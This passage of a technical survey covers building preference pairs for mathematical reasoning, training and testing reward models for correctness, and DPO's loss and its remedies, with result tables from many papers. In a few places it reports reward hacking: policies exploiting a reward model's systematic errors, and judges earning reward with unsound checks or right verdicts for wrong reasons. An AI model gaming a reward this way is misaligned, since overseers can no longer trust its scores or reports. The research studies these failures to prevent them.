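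Di and colleagues paired the generated solutions with correct solutions from three target models already trained with reinforcement learning. They compared these pairs with pairs that used ordinary sampled mistakes. The table gives averages over the five mathematics tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Target model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | Then DPO with plausible wrong solutions |
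|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.98% | 37.82% | 38.46% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.81% | 25.84% | 29.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.12% | 18.48% | 19.57% |

Training on plausible wrong solutions beat training on ordinary ones by 0.6 to 3.3 points, but it improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The abstract's larger figure of 2.03% matches the gain over a model fine-tuned on wrong solutions after reinforcement learning. The clearest gain for Qwen2.5-7B was on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, where its score rose from 11.00% to 14.67%, or about one extra problem, but its scores on two other mathematics tests fell. The results table includes no measure of variation between training runs, so gains this small could be due to chance.

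Di and colleagues found stronger evidence about bad pairs by removing parts of the reward. They used Qwen2.5-7B before any reinforcement learning, when it averaged 33.28%. The full method raised the average to 34.53%. Without the format check, the generator could omit the answer or break the format, and the average fell to 31.54%. Without the reward model's score, which favoured convincing arguments, the average was 32.32%. In both cases, preference training on poor rejected solutions was worse than none.

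### The gap between generators and the gap within a pair

A developer can also create a quality gap by taking chosen solutions from a strong model and rejected ones from a weak model. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish this generator gap from the gap within a pair, since a strong model sometimes writes a poor solution and a weak model sometimes writes a good one. To measure the gap within pairs, they had GPT-OSS-120B rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including correct use of the given facts, accurate calculation and whether each step follows from the last (step coherence).

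Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B with rejected solutions from the three-billion-parameter model s1-3B and chosen solutions from increasingly capable models. As those models improved, the average gap in step coherence between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points. Performance on science and programming tests rose steadily, but mathematics scores barely changed. They suggest that Nemotron-8B was already too good at mathematics to gain much.

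Pairs from two weak models were also useful. DPO that preferred s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's, without checking any answers, improved Nemotron-8B about as much as DPO on pairs of verified right and wrong solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions alone made Nemotron-8B worse, so solutions that are poor examples to imitate may still be useful in DPO if they are better than the rejected ones.

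To test selection within a dataset, the researchers ranked 16,500 pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B by the gap in each quality and kept those with the largest gaps. Training on the best 5,000 gave results on hard mathematics within 0.65 points of the full set's 60%, and step coherence was the most reliable criterion. A smaller set can therefore be enough, but showing that the selection itself helped would also require a comparison with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs.

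### When both solutions are wrong

Two wrong solutions can still form a useful pair if one is closer to correct. In the example above, the solution with the arithmetic slip is better than the one with the false rule because its method is correct. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Yao and colleagues preferred the wrong answer with fewer mistakes and reported gains on a knowledge puzzle and on writing biographies.

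Lee and colleagues tested every combination of correct and incorrect solutions as the preferred and rejected answers to 3,500 mathematics problems. All the solutions came from Nemotron-4B, and the researchers trained Nemotron-8B on each set. Before this training, Nemotron-8B's average mathematics score was about 71.1%. It rose most, to 73.0%, when the model was trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and least, to 71.9%, when both solutions were incorrect. Even training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones raised the score.

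They conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than from the answer. This explanation does not easily account for the results with reversed pairs, because incorrect solutions presumably contain worse reasoning on average. It also does not easily account for the results with wrong-over-wrong pairs, since answer labels alone do not rank one wrong solution above another. Some of the improvement may therefore come from chance, or from an effect of training that has little to do with which solution is better. If so, wrong-over-wrong pairs are a rough baseline, and correct labels add about 1.1 points. A developer who wants to use wrong-over-wrong pairs should have a judge locate the errors and rank the solutions, as in Yao and colleagues' work.

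### Searching for a rare correct solution

For a hard problem, a developer may need to sample many solutions before one passes the checker. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue that solutions found this way are more often false positives. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, then had human experts re-examine the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% incorrect at two attempts, 35% at three or four, and 49% at five to eight. Two model judges marked only 12.6% and 24.4% of the solutions in the last group incorrect, so filtering with a similar judge would probably miss many of these errors.

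Sampling more solutions brings in problems that the policy can barely solve, where outcome labels are least reliable. It does not make an accepted solution to a given problem less trustworthy, so a developer could sample widely but keep only problems on which several solutions pass.

A rare correct solution has another cost, because the policy has to change a lot to make it common. If the policy solves a problem with probability α, raising this to η on that problem requires a KL divergence of at least

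η ln(η / α) + (1 − η) ln((1 − η) / (1 − α))

To reach a 50% success rate, the minimum is 0.14 from a starting rate of one in four and 0.73 from one in sixteen.

PACE, a method proposed by Rao and colleagues, samples only two solutions. If exactly one is correct, they form a pair. If both are correct, PACE discards them. If both are wrong, the policy receives one of them and the reference answer, and writes a correction. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the policy can recover the answer from the reasoning. The correction becomes the chosen solution and the original becomes the rejected one, so the two usually share much of their content. The filter checks only the answer, so a correction whose errors cancel out can still pass.

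The table compares PACE with DPO on pairs selected from 2 or 16 samples. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Model | 2 samples | 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 20.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, without extended reasoning | 33.7% | 36.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with extended reasoning | 37.6% | 39.9% | 40.6% |

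On the three larger models, PACE was about as accurate as using 16 samples and took between a fifth and a quarter of the processing time. The evidence that more sampling reduces accuracy is weaker. With more samples, accuracy fell on Llama but rose on every Qwen model, most clearly on the smallest one without extended reasoning. When Rao and colleagues limited every method to 5,000 pairs on Llama, accuracy was 21.3% with 2 samples and 21.4% with 16, which suggests that the number of pairs may account for part of the decline.

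Faulty reference answers made extensive sampling riskier. The researchers replaced 20% of the answers with 0 and trained Llama for four rounds. With 16 samples, 28.1% of the samples they checked matched the false answer, compared with 4.9% for PACE. But sampling less was not enough to protect the policy from bad labels, since the method with only 2 samples finished at 12.7% accuracy, below both 16 samples (19.1%) and PACE (20.4%).

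### Comparing strategies

In a comparison of full solutions, a good plan can lose because of a slip, or a poor one can win by luck. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, instead compared the plans, which they call strategies. A strategy names the method, the theorems and the order of intermediate goals, but leaves out the calculations and the answer. For the counting problem, one strategy is to add the two groups and subtract the overlap, and another is to list every number from 1 to 100 and test it.

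For each of 32,000 problems, they sampled eight strategies from a Qwen3-4B model and had it attempt the problem 24 times with each, about 6.1 million attempts in total. They kept a pair only if the more successful strategy had at least a 90% probability of being truly better, assuming beforehand that every success rate was equally likely. For example, they would keep a pair with 18 and 12 successes (about 96%) but not one with 18 and 15 (about 82%). A larger model then discarded pairs whose ranking seemed unreasonable, leaving 48,413 pairs. It also wrote another 17,197 pairs of sound and flawed strategies to cover mistakes that the smaller model might not make.

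The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model that sees only the problem and the strategy, then added its score to the GRPO reward only for responses with a correct final answer. On three models, average accuracy was 1.87 to 2.93 points higher than with GRPO from the same starting point without strategy scores. GRPO without those scores reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy, so the version with them finished only 1.20 points above the starting model.

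These pairs rank strategies by how well a particular model can carry them out. An elegant method may rank below a laborious one that the model handles more reliably, and a strategy that often reaches the right answer by luck may rank high. The pairs help a policy choose an approach likely to reach the right answer, but someone still has to check the derivation.

### Where the findings conflict

Researchers disagree about how similar the two solutions should be. Di and colleagues and Rao and colleagues favour close pairs, while Lee and colleagues favour wide gaps. The conflict is smaller for mathematics, because widening the generator gap mainly helped Nemotron-8B with science and programming. Lahlou and colleagues found a similar split between mathematics and science. Rejected steps from Llama-7B gave worse results than corrupted digits on GSM8K, but better results on ARC, a set of science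 questions (77.05% against 76.02%).

Pairs with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected solutions may therefore improve general reasoning habits, while close pairs may improve mathematical accuracy. Di and colleagues' results fit this only partly, since plausible wrong solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's ARC score from 85.67% to 90.44% but slightly lowered Llama's. The studies used different target models and drew their chosen and rejected solutions from different sources. A direct test would train the same model separately on close and distant rejected solutions, with the same chosen solutions and number of pairs.

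The two studies also differ on how much correct labels matter. The four combinations that Lee and colleagues tested differed by only 1.1 points. But when Di and colleagues stopped requiring the generator's answers to be wrong, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 34.53% to 26.99%, far below its score before training. The source of the solutions may explain this. Lee and colleagues took both solutions in each pair from the same model, so the style was similar. Di and colleagues took the chosen solutions from the target model and the rejected ones from the generator. When many rejected solutions are correct, the most consistent difference between chosen and rejected solutions is which model wrote them, so training may steer the target model away from sound reasoning because the generator wrote it.

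## Training and testing a reward model for correctness

Careful pairing makes a reward model less likely to learn shortcuts such as length or layout. The developer still has to decide what the model should score and test whether the scores reflect correctness.

### Three designs and their losses

An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. When the data are preference pairs, training minimises

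L = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the data are outcome labels, r is instead the estimated probability that the solution is correct. With z = 1 for a correct solution and z = 0 for an incorrect one, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

L = −[z ln r + (1 − z) ln(1 − r)]

For a solution labelled incorrect, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, and a score of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.61. Training therefore penalizes confident scores that contradict the label, even when the label is wrong. For example, if a solution is labelled correct because it reached the right answer by luck, training penalizes a low score for it.

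A step reward model, also called a process reward model, produces a score r_t after each step t. Its loss adds up the same penalty over the steps:

L = −Σ_t [z_t ln r_t + (1 − z_t) ln(1 − r_t)]

where z_t is the label for step t.

A generative reward model writes out a check c before its verdict v. If the developer has example checks, the model can learn from them like any other text:

L = −ln p(c | x, y) − ln p(v | x, y, c)

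Reinforcement learning can also train the reward model by rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the label. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, which writes a rationale for each step before labeling it. A written check lets the model redo a calculation, and a person can read it, but it takes far more computing power than producing a single number. If only the verdict is rewarded, the model can also earn the reward with an unsound check.

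### Combining step scores

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. Given the same three solutions, the three common rules for doing this can each rank a different one first.

| Solution | Scores for steps 1 to 5 | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.59 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.75, 0.99, 0.95 | **0.69** | 0.75 | 0.95 |
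| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90, 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.40 | **0.99** |

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the labels mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product. But some developers label a step correct only if every step so far is correct. The last score is then the probability that the whole solution is correct, and multiplying the scores would count the chance of an early error several times. Under that labelling, C's scores would be inconsistent, because all five steps cannot be more likely to be error-free than the first three.

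Multiplying the step scores also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.95 give 0.36, while five at 0.85 give 0.44, so a careful long proof can score lower than a hasty short one. The minimum step score does not automatically fall with each added step, but one misjudged step can decide the ranking.

### The founding experiments

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K and trained outcome reward models, which they called verifiers, to choose among solutions. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. The verifier learned to predict that label after every token, which worked better than predicting it only at the end. They trained it with a squared-error loss and found that using cross-entropy instead made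 little difference. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions per problem.

With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then fell, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to wrong solutions that scored well. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suggested that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking thoroughly.

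In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured reasoning errors separately from final-answer errors. They used a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and sampled 96 solutions per problem. For each system they evaluated this way, raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for wrong steps. The low end of each range below counts only errors that both raters marked, and the high end counts errors that either rater marked.

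| Training of the policy | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Imitating written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitating written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
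| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |

The two policies gave nearly the same share of right answers, but the one trained only on final answers reasoned badly more often. The results for the outcome and step reward models are too close to distinguish, since 4.4% and 3.5% of 200 solutions are about nine and seven. The step model also started from the outcome model's parameters and learned from only 1,560 human-labelled solutions.

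The outcome model's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time but with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier to learn than working out the final answer. They caution that this may not hold where wrong reasoning often leads to the right answer, which rarely happens in school arithmetic.

Later evidence supports their caution. In *ProcessBench* (2024), the error-finding test described earlier, people found errors in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A correct answer is therefore strong evidence of correct reasoning on GSM8K's school problems, but on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the reasoning behind a correct answer is about as likely to be wrong as right.

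Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on MATH in 2023, using about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues, and this time step labels gave clearly better results. Their step reward model, used to choose among sampled solutions, solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of methods for improving trained models, puts the gain over outcome labels at about 8%. The outcome model therefore scored about 70% if that figure is in percentage points, or about 72% if it is relative. Either the harder problems or the larger number of labels could explain why the result differed from the earlier study's.

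Newer methods rely less on human step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a fifth of PRM800K with solutions that have only outcome labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains step reward models without reference answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, to train a model that reads ordinary prose. Developers also use step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A policy trained this way can exploit the reward model's systematic errors, as *VeriGate* (2026) describes.

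### Separating correctness from appearance

Correct solutions often look better than incorrect ones, so a reward model can score well on ordinary test solutions without judging correctness. A more informative test changes a solution's mathematics without changing its appearance, or the reverse. The counting problem from the previous section, whose correct answer is 33, can serve as an example.

| Change | Desired effect on the score |
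|---|---|
| Use 24 instead of 12 for the overlap and carry the error through | Falls sharply |
| Reword the correct solution, or make it terser | Stays the same |
| Change "1 to 100" to "1 to 200" in the problem only | Falls sharply, since the answer is now 67 |
| Add confident explanations to a wrong solution | Stays low |

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to open reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the problem, replaced it with a different one, or changed its numbers at random. In other tests, they cut the first half of the solution, the last half, or everything except the final answer. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and recorded how much each score changed.

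Removing the problem generally moved the scores least. Pairing the solution with a different problem moved them more, and changing the numbers had the largest effect of the three, especially on GSM8K. Among the cuts to the solution, leaving only the final answer had the largest effect. Cutting the last half often moved the scores more than cutting the first half, partly because the method took each solution's score from its last step.

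Xu and colleagues then made the same alterations in a best-of-N test, in which the reward models choose one of N sampled solutions. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen policy (7B), step model, N = 16 | Llama policy (1B), outcome model, N = 8 | Llama policy (1B), step model, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
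| No reward model | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Problem and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Problem removed | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of solution removed | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Last half of solution removed | 65.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Different problem | 64.5% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The Llama results are more informative than the Qwen results because selection had more room to improve accuracy. The Qwen policy solved 95.7% of GSM8K without a reward model, whereas the best system that Uesato and colleagues built reached 87.3% with one. On Llama, the outcome model kept about 70% of its benefit when the problem was missing from its input, but did slightly worse than no selection when given the wrong problem.

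Xu and colleagues show that much of a reward model's ranking comes from the solution alone, so a solution that subtly misreads the problem and then proceeds flawlessly may score well. They conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the problem. But changing the problem usually makes the solution wrong, so a large change in the score can be a sign of good judgment, and the published measure gives only the size of the change, not its direction. Solutions also often restate enough of the problem for a reward model to judge them without seeing it.

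### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A generative reward model explains its verdicts in writing, so its reasoning can be tested more directly. The model might choose the correct solution because its steps are numbered, and overlook the false theorem in the other one. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose explanations miss the deciding reason. They had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and decide whether the reward model's explanation matched it.

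On three sets of general preference data, two judges had almost the same accuracy but very different rates of spurious correctness.

| Test set | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

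Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on the test questions, while the other policy improved.

Training Qwen3-14B as a judge on its verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 to 75.5%, but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the researchers rewarded it only if the verdict was right and a second model accepted the explanation, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. Across seven judges, the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policy's average performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

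The correlation is based on only seven judges, most of them versions of two Qwen models. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and also checked the judges' explanations against them, so a valid but different explanation could count as spurious. In mathematics, the better judge mainly reduced the policy's drop in accuracy. The policy's score on AIME 2025 fell from 67.6% to 64.8% with the 14-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts alone, and to 67.2% when the same judge was also trained to give correct explanations.

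### Formal proofs with injected errors

Disputed explanations are less of a problem with formal proofs, since Lean can settle which proof is correct. It gives no partial credit, however, so a nearly complete proof fails in the same way as a hopeless one. A learned reward model could fill that gap if it can judge formal proofs. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, tested this with 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs of olympiad-level theorems from the miniF2F collection. There are 50 pairs for each of five kinds of error:

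- **Minimal change:** a correct proof with one altered detail, such as the wrong assumption.
- **Misleading comments:** a failed proof from a theorem-proving model, with added comments that present its reasoning as valid.
- **Python:** a Python program in place of a Lean proof.
- **Typical mistakes:** errors common in model-written proofs, such as a misapplied rule.
- **Long and wrong:** an elaborate proof with many intermediate results that still fails.

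Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the altered proofs, programs and comments. Lean confirmed that every incorrect proof failed, but it could not check the Python programs. A filter removed trivial errors, and the researchers inspected 50 pairs by hand.

They tested 26 models in two ways. In pointwise scoring, the model rates each proof separately and must score the correct one higher. In pairwise scoring, it compares the two proofs directly and must choose the correct one in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

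| Type of model | Best pairwise score | Best pointwise score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| Models trained as judges | 44.4% | 52.8% |
| General open models | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| Models trained to write Lean proofs | 24.4% | 36.4% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had both top scores, though it may have benefited from judging errors it had written itself. The frontier models' overall scores also appear to cover only 234 pairs. When scores are averaged over all five kinds of error, Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 56.0% pairwise but stays first, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from 45.7% to 42.8%, below the best judge.

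The pairwise scores varied widely with the kind of error.

| Kind of error | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B (judge) | CompassJudger-14B (judge) | Gödel-Prover-V2-32B (prover) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% | 8% |
| Misleading comments | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% | 28% |
| Python | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% | 46% |
| Typical mistakes | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
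| Long and wrong | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% | 22% |

The trained judges nearly always rejected answers written in Python, since they only had to recognise the language, but did badly on errors that required following the proof. CompassJudger scored 2% on long proofs, far below chance, as one would expect from a judge that mistakes elaborate structure for quality. Even Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% on failed proofs with misleading comments. The results do not include the same proofs without comments, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the comments.

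The provers' low scores suggest that learning to write proofs does not teach a model to judge them. Ulusan and colleagues point out that the provers' training rewards correct proofs but does not teach the models to detect errors. Some provers also chose mainly by the order of the proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second. Gödel-Prover-V2-8B scored only 10.8% and 4.8%, possibly because it often failed to give a usable verdict.

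Lean can already pick the better proof in every pair of Lean proofs in this benchmark. It cannot rank two failed proofs by how close they came to being correct, and the benchmark does not test that ability.

### Finding the wrong step

A judge can choose the better of two solutions without knowing where the worse one goes wrong. *ProcessBench* tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step. Half of its 3,400 solutions have correct final answers. Among the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, 259 are flawed, and a scorer that perfectly predicted whether final answers were correct would still approve them.

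*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises the first results. Most step reward models did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They often did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step, and worse than a step model fine-tuned on PRM800K. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, performed about as well as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini.

PRMBench (Song et al., 2025) tests whether a model detects redundant reasoning, circular reasoning and missing conditions, as well as false steps. A circular argument may contain no false statement, so a model that checks only for false statements can miss it.

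Researchers still use these tests to study step reward models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* evaluates its model on ProcessBench, and *BioPRM* (2026), a study of biological protocols, cites both benchmarks as evidence of the limits of learned step verifiers. But the ranking above compares models from 2024, and the frontier models of 2026 are far better at mathematics. A developer choosing a judge now would need to rerun the tests, preferably on solutions from the policy the judge will score.

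## Fine-tuning the model directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model, which saves a stage of training and removes a model that might score wrong solutions too highly. However, the DPO loss can fall steadily while the model becomes less likely to produce the correct solutions in the data.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the optimal policy for a given reward, which appeared in the first section:

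π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both solutions to a problem, so it cancels. Writing π for the policy in training, the difference becomes

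m = β [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this margin in place of the score gap:

L = −ln sigmoid(m)

Each training step then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β · sigmoid(−m) · [∇ ln π(chosen) − ∇ ln π(rejected)]

where ∇ ln π points towards the parameters that make a solution more likely. In words, the step pushes the chosen solution up and the rejected one down, with equal weight on each. The factor sigmoid(−m) sets the size of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference are identical. It falls to 0.21 at m = 1.3 and 0.02 at m = 4, and it approaches 1 if the policy moves towards the rejected solution. So if the rest of the data teach sound mathematics, a pair with the wrong label keeps pulling strongly after the correctly labelled pairs have faded.

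### When the correct solution becomes less likely

A solution's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose β = 0.1 and the chosen solution has 100 tokens. Its log-probability starts at −50, which is an average probability of about 61% per token. The rejected solution starts at −52. The table shows three possible results of training.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin m | Loss | Probability of the chosen solution |
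|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −52 | 0 | 0.69 | |
| Both fall | −55 | −70 | 1.3 | 0.24 | About 150 times lower |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −45 | −60 | 1.3 | 0.24 | About 150 times higher |
| Only the chosen rises | −37 | −52 | 1.3 | 0.24 | About 440,000 times higher |

The loss is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the gap between the two changes. When both solutions become less likely, the lost probability goes to outputs outside the pair, and the loss does not measure whether those are correct. Log-probabilities also cannot rise above 0 but can fall without limit, so training can always widen the margin by making the rejected solution less likely.

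Pairs that share most of their text make the problem worse. For example, two solutions to the earlier counting problem might be identical until one ends "= 33, so there are 33 such numbers" and the other "= 31, so there are 31 such numbers". Everything before the first difference has the same probability in both solutions and cancels out of the margin, so the loss does nothing to keep it likely. After the difference, training raises the probability of "so there are" following 33 and lowers it following 31. Because the model processes the two contexts in nearly the same way, these updates mostly cancel, and what remains can lower the probability of the correct ending too. Closely matched pairs help to isolate a mathematical error, as the section on choosing pairs explained, but they need more protection against this side effect.

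A lower likelihood does not always mean lower accuracy, because the lost probability may go to other correct solutions to the same problem. In the example, the average probability per token falls only from 61% to 58%, which may not change the answer the policy gives.

### Keeping correct solutions likely

The simplest remedy is to reward the chosen solution's likelihood directly. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

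L = −ln sigmoid(m) − α ln π(chosen) / length

With α = 1, the total loss in the example is 0.79 if the chosen solution's log-probability falls to −55 and 0.69 if it rises to −45. At m = 1.3, DPO pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down with equal strength, about 0.021. The added term increases the upward push on the chosen solution by 0.01, and this increase does not shrink as the margin grows.

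DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), applies a penalty only if the chosen solution has become less likely than it was under the reference model. It replaces the margin with

m − βλ · max(0, ln(π_ref(chosen) / π(chosen)))

With λ = 5, the first result in the table has an adjusted margin of −1.2 and a loss of 1.46, which is higher than the loss before training. The other two results have no penalty.

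The developer can also collect fresh pairs during training. A fixed set gradually stops resembling the policy's current output, and further training on it mostly lowers the likelihood of mistakes the policy no longer makes. In iterative training, the developer samples new solutions from the latest policy, pairs them, and makes that policy the new reference, so the margin restarts at zero. However, β then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it ends up from the original model.

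### Iterative training, round by round

Pang and colleagues combined fresh pairs with the likelihood term in an experiment on Llama-2-70B-Chat, a 2023 model. For each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, they sampled 30 solutions and labelled each as correct or wrong by its final answer. They added the human-written solution to the correct group so that it was never empty, then formed ten pairs per problem. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. In the third and fourth rounds, they sampled more randomly, hoping to get enough wrong solutions.

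The method was similar for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. The table also includes the results of other kinds of training on the first round's data.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO only | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
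| Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 20.8% | 86.7% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

Adding the likelihood term raised the first round's accuracy on GSM8K from 61.8% to 73.1% with the same pairs. The log-probabilities are consistent with the explanation above. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely on GSM8K and only slightly more likely on the other two tests, while DPO with the added term made them more likely on all three. Training the model to imitate the chosen solutions before DPO did not have the same effect, so the likelihood term has to be active during the preference training.

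Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone also made the rejected solutions more likely, since the two resemble each other. The full loss beat this fine-tuning by 7.9 points on GSM8K but by only 0.9 on MATH, so most of the first-round gain on MATH, the harder test, was achievable without any rejected solutions.

Newly sampled pairs helped more than extra pairs from the same model. Doubling the number of pairs in round 1 raised GSM8K accuracy to 74.8%, while running a second round instead raised it to 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds added only 3.1 and 0.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 by the third round because the model no longer got many of the questions wrong.

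Much of the gain in round 1 may have come from the model more consistently giving answers it could already find, rather than from new ability. With majority voting, where the untrained model answered each GSM8K problem 32 times and the most common answer counted, it scored 70.7%, close to the trained model's single-answer score after round 1. Later rounds exceeded that majority-vote score. Pang and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning behind the correct answers was sound.

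### Preferences between steps

Comparing whole solutions penalizes correct steps along with wrong ones. If a rejected solution uses a false rule for the overlap and then correctly calculates 25 + 16 − 4 = 37, DPO makes both the false rule and the correct subtraction less likely. Step-level methods compare solutions that share the same text up to a single step and branch there.

| Method | Where the alternatives branch | What is fixed | Source of the preference |
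|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole solutions | At the first token that differs | The problem | Usually the final answer |
| Step-DPO | At the first wrong step | The problem and the correct steps before it | A judge finds the error, and sampling supplies a correct step |
| SVPO | At any step in a search tree | The problem and all earlier steps | How often each branch leads to the right answer |
| Step-KTO | No pair | The problem, and for each step the earlier steps | Separate verdicts on the steps and the final answer |

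*Step-DPO* (2024) applies the ordinary DPO loss to the probability of a single step, given everything before it. In the counting problem, the fixed part would be "There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6." The chosen step counts the 8 multiples of 12, and the rejected one counts the 4 multiples of 24. The method helps because it leaves out the later text, which may contain correct work in the rejected solution and mistakes in the chosen one. Fixing the shared opening doesn't itself help, since the opening cancels in whole-solution DPO too.

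Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, used tree search to find the pairs. Their method, SVPO, has the policy generate several next steps, follows some of them to an answer, and scores each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong. A step's value is the average score of the answers reached from it, and when two steps share the same history, SVPO treats the one with the higher value as the chosen step. It also trains a value model, a small addition to the policy that predicts these values, and keeps the policy's preferences consistent with the value model.

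They tested SVPO on DeepSeekMath-7B, which could run Python code for its calculations. GaoKao2023 contains Chinese university entrance questions, and OCWCourses contains university coursework.

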